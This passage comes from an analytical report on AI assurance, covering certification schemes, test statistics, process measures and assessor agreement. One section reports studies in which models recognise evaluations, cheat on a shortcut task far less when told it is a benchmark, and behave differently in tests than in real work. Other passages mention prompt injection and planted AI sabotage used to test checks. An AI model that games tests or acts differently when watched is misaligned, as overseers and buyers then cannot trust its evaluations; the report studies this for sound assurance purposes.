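The documents had reported accuracy, which looked tolerable. Testing revealed the other two problems in the first column. A blind guess among four emotions warrants 25% confidence, so 27% is hardly better. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options, and for four options it can't exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The original model gave almost the same probability to every emotion. The images also had no labels for race, gender or age, so the team had to use other software to help add them before it could examine fairness.

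The improved model passed on both dimensions. It recognised emotions correctly in 70% of female and 66% of male faces. The figures by race were nearly 70% for Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American faces. For people aged 70 or over, the figure was only 46%. The team accepted this as a known limitation because it could not find more images of older people and they are not the installation's main audience.

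The testing is more convincing than the decision that the model passed. The model needed an overall accuracy of at least 60%, and it falls well short of that for the oldest group. The same people built the model, judged which gaps were acceptable and declared the result, so in ISO/IEC's terms this was a first-party assessment. The two accuracy figures also come from different sets of images, so part of the rise may not be real. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all predictions, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points.

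Autischer and colleagues do not claim that their result satisfies the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. Completing it also does not replace the legal assessment that leads to an EU declaration. A provider would still need a quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. It must also check that the use is legal, since the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes.

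The Commission's later citation of EN 18286 helps a provider only with the management system. For now, the provider would also need a notified body, because the Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics.

### Locating the weakness in a robotaxi

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, June 2026) keeps the ISO/IEC 42001 audit and adds a diagnosis of where the system is weak. The method is for AI that controls machines, such as vehicles and robots. Nobody tests the machine, because the diagnosis comes entirely from evidence that the management audit has already collected.

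The assessor answers 159 questions, one for each obligation in the standard's main clauses, and 26 rules turn the answers into the usual findings, such as a minor or major nonconformity. For each question, the assessor then records which part of the system the evidence concerns, either governance or one of seven layers that range from the moving parts, through sensors and AI decision-making, to human supervision. The assessor also gives scores from 0 to 4 for traceability, consistent operation, monitoring, improvement and coordination between layers. Further rules derive a maturity level from the scores, compare it with a target that rises with the possible harm, and recommend an action.

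To test this, the researchers invented a company called Meridian Robotics and wrote its records. Meridian has excellent emergency stops, but it doesn't monitor how its AI models perform in service, and its management system excludes the network that carries stop commands. Meridian met 143 of the 159 obligations. Only 49 of those 143 (34%) reached "high assurance", an average score of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Other definitions of high assurance gave between 22% and 46%. Since the company is fictional, the numbers only illustrate how a firm can meet most of its obligations and still have little evidence that its controls keep working.

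Surve and colleagues then applied the method to a real accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began to pull over, as programmed, while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. It was no longer tracking her position, its control logic selected the wrong response, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how Cruise reported the accident.

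The researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions from public records, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. One major nonconformity concerned Cruise's communication and disclosure, and another concerned the car's behaviour after a collision. An ordinary audit report would give both the same grade. The researchers' diagnosis assigns the first to governance and the second to decision-making and control, so Cruise would respond to the first with checks on disclosure, and to the second by validating the control logic and making the car remain stationary after a collision.

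All of this is hindsight. Accident reports mostly describe failures, and the researchers acknowledge that they used the same records to code and interpret the case. The exercise can't show whether an audit in September 2023 would have drawn attention to the pull-over manoeuvre. A test with a dummy under the car would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought of that sequence of events.

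### How many tests are enough

Those who defend process evidence reply that tests can't establish very low failure rates. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

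This rule puts the hiring model's error rate below 0.3% after 1,000 clean applications. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument famous. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA discussed aircraft controls, for which the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take over three centuries. Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find bugs requires about as much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side requires assuming that they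 fail independently, which nobody can verify to the necessary precision.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if testers have no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

Aviation fills the gap largely with evidence about development. Its software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. Defenders of process standards can fairly cite aviation's safety record, but they can't cite Littlewood and Strigini, who also considered evidence from good development methods and found it too weak to support claims of such extreme reliability. They advised caution about giving software jobs that require it.

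The argument is weaker for AI. Aircraft software has to run in real time, whereas a developer can put three million short questions to a language model in parallel, if it can mark the answers reliably. Many of the failures that matter are also common. A bias that affects 5% of applicants shows up in a few hundred CVs, and a buyer should insist on tests for faults like that. The argument still holds for rare disasters and for agents whose tasks take hours.

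In other respects AI makes testing harder. The formula requires independent trials that resemble actual use, but 900 rewordings of one attack are closer to one trial than to 900, and an attacker looks for inputs that the testers missed. The formula also assumes a fixed system, so strictly the count of trials starts again after every retraining. AI also weakens process evidence, because nobody can trace the individual parameters of a trained model back to a requirement, as aircraft engineers can with code.

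In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose reducing the evidence needed about the model by surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can understand and verify. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and a guard misses one such error in 1,000, the combination fails once in a million cases, and testers can check each rate with about 3,000 trials. But this works only if the two fail independently, the assumption that troubled Butler and Finelli. For example, a guard that relies on the same camera as the model may miss the same pedestrian.

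### When the model suspects a test

The formula also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. AI models can come to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to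 a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The 96% figure measures suspicion and not its effect on results, which could be to make them better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. True and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

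In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Even so, it suggests that a certifier using a recognisable test could have reported about a fifth of Fable 5.2's true cheating rate.

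Because test results can err in both directions, certifiers can't apply a standard correction, and developers give them little help. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed. Without such an estimate, even three million clean tests would establish only how rarely the model fails in tests.

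An auditor of the process has the same problem, because the test reports in the company's files come from the same tests. But the auditor can also ask whether the company compares its test results with what its models do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, each of which has its own shortcomings.

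### AIUC-1: tests and audits together

Some certifiers now sell both kinds of evidence in one package. The main example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for such agents. Schellman, which works with AIUC, lists the standard's six principles as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence.

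An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It starts with deciding which of a company's agents to include. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard, helps it close any gaps, and then attacks the agent in scenarios based on real incidents. These include unsafe tool use, leaked data and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, according to Schellman. An audit of the evidence follows, and AIUC repeats the tests at least every quarter.

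KPMG (2026) reports that its certified product, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests. If 900 independent tests had resembled ordinary use and the product had passed them all, they would put the failure rate below about one in 300. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 33 times a day. But the tests covered several risks, so there is less evidence on each. Adversarial tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they provide little evidence of how often an agent will fail in normal work.

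In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, optionally, over matters such as availability and privacy. A "Type 2" report covers how the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Some companies already have both, including Fieldguide (2026), an audit software maker with an AIUC-1 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

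The tests can show a buyer that an agent gives away customer data when an email contains a hidden instruction. The SOC 2 examination can show whether the company restricts who may change the agent's permissions, reviews those changes and follows up on incidents. Its criteria date from 2017, before such agents existed, and the AICPA has proposed an update. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

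Schellman's chief executive, Desai, whose firm sells these services, calls the pairing promising. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, and that an evaluator who helped design the controls "deserves scrutiny". The second warning applies to AIUC, which helps clients close gaps before it tests and certifies them. Certifiers of management systems are not allowed to give that help to clients they certify.

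The two halves are most useful together when an agent changes. A company that releases weekly puts out about a dozen versions between quarterly tests, and AIUC will have tested only one or two of them. A SOC 2 auditor can sample the others and check whether the company tested and approved each one before customers used it.

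## What can be counted in AI development

Suppose an auditor checks all 40 model versions that the hiring company released last year and finds bias test reports for 36 of them. The share of releases tested, 90%, is a process measure, a number that describes how work is done. A buyer can't get this information from a certificate. If the share was 70% the year before, the company has probably become more careful, but it may also have changed what it counts as a release.

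A measure is useful to an auditor if she can check it against records and the company can't easily improve the number without improving the work. Many measures of AI development meet the first condition, but far fewer meet the second.

### Seven measures and their weak points

| Type | Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Evidence | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Evaluation before release | Releases that went through every required evaluation first | All releases, including internal ones | Release log, dated test reports | Call a release a minor update |
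| Coverage | Data with documented origin | Training data with a recorded source and terms of use | All training data, by volume | Data inventory, licences, collection logs | Enter "public web" as the source |
| Repeatability | Reproducible training runs | Runs that a second team repeated within a set tolerance | Runs the auditor selected for repetition | Stored code, data, settings and results | Widen the tolerance |
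| Speed | Time from reported risk to correction | Reports corrected within the deadline | All reports whose deadline has passed | Issue tracker, record of each fix | Close the report before fixing the problem |
| Outcome | Faults found after release | Faults first found after release | All faults found, before or after | Fault records, complaints, incident reports | Stop looking after release |
| Conformance | Deviations from approved procedure | Required steps that staff skipped or changed | All required steps in the sampled work | The procedure, compared with logs | Write a looser procedure |
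| Foresight | Accuracy of capability forecasts | Sum of squared forecast errors | Forecasts with known outcomes | Dated forecasts, later test results | Add forecasts that are almost certain to be right |

The denominator is often easier to manipulate than the numerator. If the hiring company reclassifies its four untested versions as minor updates, it has tested 36 releases out of 36. The auditor should therefore take the number of releases from a source the testing team doesn't control, such as the record of what went onto the servers.

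The percentage also depends on the unit counted. A developer with documents for nine of its ten data sets can report 90%, but if the tenth data set holds four-fifths of the text, only 20% of the text is documented.

The average time to correction can hide the worst cases because it leaves out reports that are still open. A company that receives ten risk reports, corrects eight within five days and leaves two open for 200 days can truthfully claim an average of five days or less. The share of all reports corrected within 14 days would be 80%, because this measure counts the two open reports as failures.

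A low rate of deviations can mean that staff follow the procedure, that nobody records departures from it, or that the procedure requires little. The hiring company's manual requires a test on 5,000 applications and a second signature. If the company replaced this with "an appropriate test", almost nothing would count as a deviation. An auditor who reports the deviation rate should also report changes to the procedure.

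VDA QMC treats measurement and problem resolution as separate processes, so an Automotive SPICE assessor can also rate how well a supplier collects such numbers.

### The ML Test Score

Google engineers tried to turn good practice in machine learning into a single number almost a decade ago. Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score* (2017), listed 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for carrying out a test by hand and circulating the documented results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals:

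score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring).

Suppose the hiring company earns 5 points for data, 4.5 for its model, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring. It has 16.5 of the 28 possible points, but its score is 1, the lowest of the four. In Breck and colleagues' interpretation, a score of 1 means that there may be serious holes in the system's reliability, while a score above 3 is appropriate for mission-critical systems. Because the lowest section sets the score, the company can't make up for neglected monitoring with more data tests, much as one weak attribute can hold down a capability level.

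Within a section, however, every test counts equally. The company could raise its monitoring score from 1 to 2 by automating an alert for slow responses, and still not check whether the model's predictions have got worse.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One of the least used tests checked that a model receives the same kind of input in service as in training, although mismatches had caused problems for many teams. The interviews sometimes revealed more than the scores. One team was sure that its speech system couldn't be biased because it dealt only with "vectors of numbers". When asked whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it hadn't considered the question.

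One infrastructure test is whether training is reproducible. Ideally, training twice on the same data produces identical models, so engineers can tell whether a code change altered anything. Breck and colleagues acknowledge that this often fails, because training uses random numbers and parallel computers may process the data in a different order each time. An auditor therefore has to allow some difference between the two models, and should set limits on more than overall accuracy, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models with similar test scores can behave differently under new conditions. Nobody will repeat a frontier developer's largest training run for an audit, but an auditor could ask the company to restart it from a saved point and repeat a few hours. This would test the records but not the finished model.

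The ML Test Score is now mainly of historical interest. It was written for models that are retrained continuously and answer quickly, such as those that predict ad clicks. None of its 28 tests checks whether a model could help with a cyberattack or whether an agent stays within its permissions.

### Numbers attached to a claim

A score of 4 on a list of good practices doesn't show whether a particular system is safe. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, deals with this by attaching numbers to the claims in a safety case. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard prescribes the topics the safety case must address.

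UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), an SPI is a metric, supported by evidence, that the developer compares with a threshold to decide whether a claim still holds. The aim is to detect, during operation, safeguards that looked adequate at the design stage but don't work.

The pedestrian-detection supplier might claim that its model detects people early enough for the car to stop. A suitable SPI would be the number of late detections per 10,000 kilometres, with a threshold of one. If cars on the road record three, the claim fails and the supplier has to find out why, even if nobody was hurt. How smoothly the car takes corners is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

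Process measures can work the same way. The supplier could claim that it corrects known hazards promptly, provided that it fixes 95% of serious reports within 14 days. The auditor then knows why the number matters and what follows if the supplier misses the threshold. But the supplier chose both the claim and the threshold, so the auditor still has to ask whether 14 days is soon enough.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that frontier developers use key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators, which are proxies for how well safeguards work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers assign a probability to each step of a risk scenario, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and set control thresholds that keep this risk within their tolerance.

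Suppose a developer expects 20 serious attempts a year to use its model for an attack on a power grid. Its filter misses 1% of such attempts, and one in ten of those leads to a working attack. The estimated risk is

20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 attacks a year,

or one every 50 years. An auditor can check the filter's miss rate by sending it harmful requests. She can't check the "one in ten", because no one has a record of such attacks to count. If the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, the risk lies between one attack in 500 years and one in five. The filter threshold is still worth having, but the calculation doesn't show that it is strict enough.

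### When the number improves and the work doesn't

Suppose the pedestrian-detection supplier finds 45 faults before a release and 15 afterwards. The share that escaped its tests is

15 / (45 + 15) = 25%.

For its next release, the supplier makes just as many mistakes and tests just as well, but it cuts the team that studies recordings from cars on the road. It again finds 45 faults before release, but only 5 afterwards, so the rate falls to 5 / 50 = 10%. The software is no better, and the cars now contain ten more faults that the supplier doesn't know about. If a competitor made it easier for drivers to report problems, and so found 30 faults after release instead of 15, its rate would rise to 30 / 75 = 40%.

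The supplier could also reach 10% by logging 90 spelling mistakes as faults before release, since 15 / 150 gives the same result.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in a 1997 article about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

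As long as no contract depends on the escape rate, it probably reflects how well the supplier tests. Once a certificate depends on it, the supplier has a reason to lower it as cheaply as possible, and searching less lowers it while saving money. This can happen without deliberate cheating, for example when a manager who has to cut a budget starts with the team whose work keeps making the figures worse.

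One defence is to measure how well a company's checks find problems. Alan Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI include a version of this among 14 measures for companies that use AI to do AI research, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a realistic copy of the company's systems, and count how often its checks catch it.

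An auditor could also plant ordinary faults. If she plants 20 and the supplier finds 12, its search catches about 60% of faults. If it also finds 45 real faults, there were probably about 45 / 0.6 = 75 real faults in total. This assumes the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. But a supplier that searched less would now find fewer planted faults and get a worse result.

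Forecasts of capabilities resist one kind of manipulation but not another. Suppose a company forecasts three milestones with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first happens. Its Brier score, the average squared error, is

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.16.

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so the company did somewhat better. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% gets her best expected score by saying 60%.

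A company can still improve its forecasting score by choosing easy questions. Suppose it adds seven forecasts that give a 2% chance to very unlikely events, such as its chatbot running a car factory alone by Christmas. None of them happens, so each adds only 0.0004 to the total squared error, and the average over ten forecasts drops to about 0.05, even though the company is no better at predicting the capabilities that matter. It can also influence the outcomes it forecasts. If it has forecast that no model will pass a certain hacking test by June, it can put off the test until July.

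To prevent this, the auditor could choose the questions and the test dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices, and that they protect the criteria against gaming. An auditor who changes her measures every year makes them harder to game, but she loses the comparison with earlier years that made the numbers attractive. A sensible compromise would be to keep a few measures fixed and vary the rest without notice.

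### What still needs judgement

The quality of a threat model is hard to measure by counting. An auditor can record how many scenarios it contains, when the company last revised it and who approved it, but a threat model with 200 routine scenarios can still leave out the important one. The auditor can also check how many of last year's incidents the threat model anticipated. Anticipating only two out of eight would be damning, but a company could get eight out of eight by writing "misuse by malicious users" and counting every incident under it. This check also can't cover catastrophes that have never happened. A specialist has to read the threat model and think about what is missing.

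Staff willingness to raise concerns is hard to measure by counting reports, because the same count can be read in opposite ways. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses among its indicators of readiness. An auditor can confirm that a company has such a mechanism. But if the number of reported near misses doubles, the work may have become more dangerous or the staff more candid, and a year without reports may mean that staff are afraid to make them.

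The anonymous surveys that Homewood and colleagues suggest would help here, since an auditor can count how many employees say they would report a problem. Their suggestion of bonuses for compliance could backfire if the company measures compliance by the number of recorded deviations. Staff would then be paid to leave deviations out of the record, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees were prepared to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. An auditor would learn more from interviews about what happened to the last five people who raised a serious concern.

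Even good numbers may not be enough to answer a question, as METR found when it studied Anthropic's internal data. A precise threshold can also miss part of the broad worry it is meant to capture. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that AI might rapidly improve itself.

An auditor can still use counts to decide where to apply her judgement. If one team reports no near misses while similar teams report dozens, she can interview that team first.

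### When AI writes most of the code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*), but many process measures assume that people write the code and other people read it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing code would need 40 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace. The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

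AI-written code can distort simple measures such as faults per thousand lines. Suppose a program of 10,000 lines has 30 faults, or three per thousand. If an AI system writes a wordier version with 25,000 lines and 50 faults, the rate falls to two per thousand even though the program has 20 more faults.

The share of changes that a human has reviewed is a more important measure, because many companies rely on review as a control. Bodkin and colleagues studied it in public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. They excluded accounts that submitted automated changes in bulk.

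| | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a human review, no AI use detected | About 80% | About 80% |
| Changes with a human review, bulk accounts | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Reviewers' comments per thousand lines, no AI use detected | 100 (index) | 46 |
| Reviewers' comments per thousand lines, AI use detected | 100 (index) | 36 |

The comments suggest that reviewers were giving much less attention to each line, a change that an auditor who looked only at the first row would miss. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or 2.83 times as much. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.36 gives about 1.0, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines a median with a pooled average.

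There are less worrying explanations. Automated tools may now catch the small mistakes that reviewers used to comment on, and AI-written code may contain more routine lines that need no comment. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only where it left traces, so some of the changes in the "no AI" rows probably involved AI. Commercial developers may also work differently from those on public projects. Still, the study shows how a review rate can stay at 80% while the reviews become less detailed.

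Chan and colleagues propose checking whether reviewing AI-generated outputs works. A company would take a random sample of these outputs and record who or what reviewed each one, which defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. If code that humans had reviewed had as many defects in use as code they hadn't, the reviews would seem to achieve little. This comparison can mislead if the company sends its riskiest changes to human reviewers, so the company should group changes by similar risk and choose at random which ones humans review. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors.

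They make a related point about lists of which actions an AI system may take without approval. A list can require a human signature before every large training run, but the person signing may barely review the request. An auditor can look for signs of this, such as an engineer who approves 2,000 lines in 90 seconds.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures, which would address Chan and colleagues' concern that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. But Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the published figures measures whether staff understand the work. The rate at which people intervene in an agent's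 work comes closest, but a person can tell an agent to retry after a failed test without reading any of the code.

They therefore propose comprehension audits, in which an independent expert picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and questions the staff responsible at short notice. The staff have to explain the design, the reasons for it and how it can fail, without asking an AI system for answers. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they fail the audit, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until someone understands it.

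The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If staff would fail on 25% of the company's work, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, so Bodkin and colleagues would also use signs of hasty review to choose what to examine.

No developer has yet tried the method, and Bodkin and colleagues consider their grading rules immature. A company could track the audits' failure rate from quarter to quarter, but each failure would be one examiner's judgement of how well someone had answered, and another examiner might have passed the same answer.

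## Whether ratings agree between assessors and compare between organisations

Interrater agreement is the extent to which independent assessors give the same ratings to the same evidence. If examiners often disagree about the same answers, a company's failure rate in comprehension audits depends as much on who examined its staff as on how well they understand their work. Even when assessors agree perfectly, two companies' ratings may not be comparable, because the companies may define a term such as "release" differently.

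### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors separately check the same 50 controls at the hiring company, with these results:

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| First assessor fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 44 | 6 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of the 50 controls, or 84%. But each of them passes 88% of the controls, so they would often agree even if they chose the failures by drawing lots. The agreement to expect by chance is the probability that both pass a control plus the probability that both fail it:

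0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.24.

Kappa is 1 if the assessors always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. These two assessors achieved about a quarter of the agreement possible beyond chance. Of the ten controls that at least one assessor failed, both failed only two.

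Kappa also depends on how many controls pass. If both assessors had passed 21 controls, both had failed another 21, and each had passed four of the remaining eight that the other failed, they would again have agreed on 84%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. At a well-run company where almost everything passes, kappa can be low even though the assessors rarely disagree, so it is best to publish the whole table.

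### The SPICE trials

Much of the evidence on how far process assessors agree comes from the SPICE project, which tested drafts of its standard in real assessments during the 1990s. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, reports on a 1996 assessment at an aircraft manufacturer in Britain. The assessors examined projects to develop software for the test rigs that the company used to check aircraft electronics before installing them.

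For each process, one assessor came from inside the company and one from outside. They attended the same interviews, took their own notes and gave their ratings before discussing them. They rated 21 process instances (a process as carried out by one project) this way, covering 15 processes.

The researchers required a kappa above 0.4, which they considered a modest standard. Nine processes met it, and on four the assessors agreed perfectly. The other six missed it:

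| Process | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Integrating and testing software | The assessors agreed on 94% of ratings, but nearly all the ratings were the same, so kappa gave them little credit |
| Maintenance | The inside assessor, a senior manager, rated much lower than the outsider, and they agreed no more than by chance |
| Quality assurance | The outsider rated lower; the insider relied partly on knowledge that the interviewees had not mentioned |
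| Defining the process | The same outsider again rated lower, and it was unclear which assessor was biased |
| Implementing the design | Disagreements went in both directions |
| Peer reviews | Disagreements went in both directions |

The senior manager was the stricter of the two assessors on maintenance, although one might expect insiders to be lenient. The last two rows are the most worrying because the ratings depended on who gave them and neither assessor was always stricter, so a company could not correct for the difference by adjusting one assessor's ratings.

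A later study, *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), found higher agreement. It examined 40 process instances in two departments of the French drug company Sanofi, using the next version of the standard. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 for the five attributes of levels 1 to 3, and was 0.70 for the resulting capability level. The lowest figure was for work product management, the attribute that kept the pedestrian-detection supplier at level 1.

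These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 1996. Simon and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between neighbouring ratings as less serious than one between distant ratings. The same two outsiders also made all the ratings, and they had worked together before, according to *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments* (El Emam, Simon and colleagues, 1998), a further analysis of the same assessments. They may therefore have agreed more than two strangers would.

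*Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) provides the broadest figures. It pooled four studies, including the one at the aircraft manufacturer, which together covered 70 process instances from 19 projects in seven European organisations. The median kappa was 0.62, with a quarter of the instances below about 0.44 and a quarter above 0.78.

El Emam started with 75 instances but dropped five. In four of them every rating fell into the same category, so he couldn't calculate kappa. He dropped the fifth because one assessor had shown extreme bias, so the remaining figures slightly overstate agreement. But the figures compare individual assessors, and he expects teams of two or three to give more repeatable ratings.

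Under a widely used guideline, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, though its inventors admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. El Emam's quartiles avoid that problem by ranking an assessment against others of its kind, but they don't show how much agreement a carmaker needs before it awards a contract based on a rating.

### Where assessors had doubts

*An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model* (El Emam and Jung, 2000) reports questionnaire answers from the lead assessors of 57 assessments in the trials, 40 people in all. The assessors rated their confidence that they understood each attribute well enough to judge it consistently and repeatably. For the attributes of levels 1 to 3, between 93% and 100% of the answers were "very confident" or "fully confident". For levels 4 and 5, only 70% to 74% were, excluding about a third of the assessments,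 in which the question did not apply.

Assessors can be confident in their ratings and still disagree with each other or be wrong. But people who had volunteered to try out a new standard had little reason to exaggerate their doubts. Levels 4 and 5 also suit AI development least, so a developer that advertises a level 4 rating should expect questions about how its assessors reached it.

Nearly all the assessors in the survey (98%) said that their team understood the difference between the four ratings. But when El Emam and Jung asked about each boundary separately, 44% said they often had difficulty telling Largely from Partially achieved. That boundary can decide which level a process reaches. If another team had put the pedestrian-detection supplier's work product management at 55% instead of 40%, its training process would have been at level 2.

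El Emam and Jung recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessors change the doubtful ratings and see whether the capability level changes. This takes almost no extra work, and a carmaker could insist on it. Automotive SPICE still uses the same four ratings, though with newer definitions. Its assessors may find machine learning harder to rate than the software of the 1990s because they have seen fewer examples of good practice.

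### What a second team would find

In the SPICE studies, both assessors heard every answer and had the same documents. If one forgot to ask what happens when a test fails, the other could ask. El Emam points out that the studies therefore measured agreement between raters, not between whole assessments. Interviewing everyone twice would have cost much more, and staff might have learned from the first interview what to say in the second.

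Two certification bodies that audit the same company separately will also see different evidence. At the hiring company, an auditor who samples six of the 40 releases has about a 51% chance of missing the four untested ones. If two auditors draw separate samples, the chance that exactly one of them finds a problem is

2 × 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.50.

Even if two auditors would judge every file identically, half the time one would report a lapse and the other wouldn't, so agreement between complete audits is probably lower than the SPICE figures.

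Probably no one has yet published a study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 auditors agree with each other or whether their findings can be compared between organisations. The standard dates only from December 2023, and a full test would require a company to hire two certification bodies and let someone publish where their findings differed. Neither the company nor the certifiers have much reason to volunteer. Until someone runs such a test, a buyer can't know how much a certificate depends on who carried out the audit.

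### How consistently people grade AI companies

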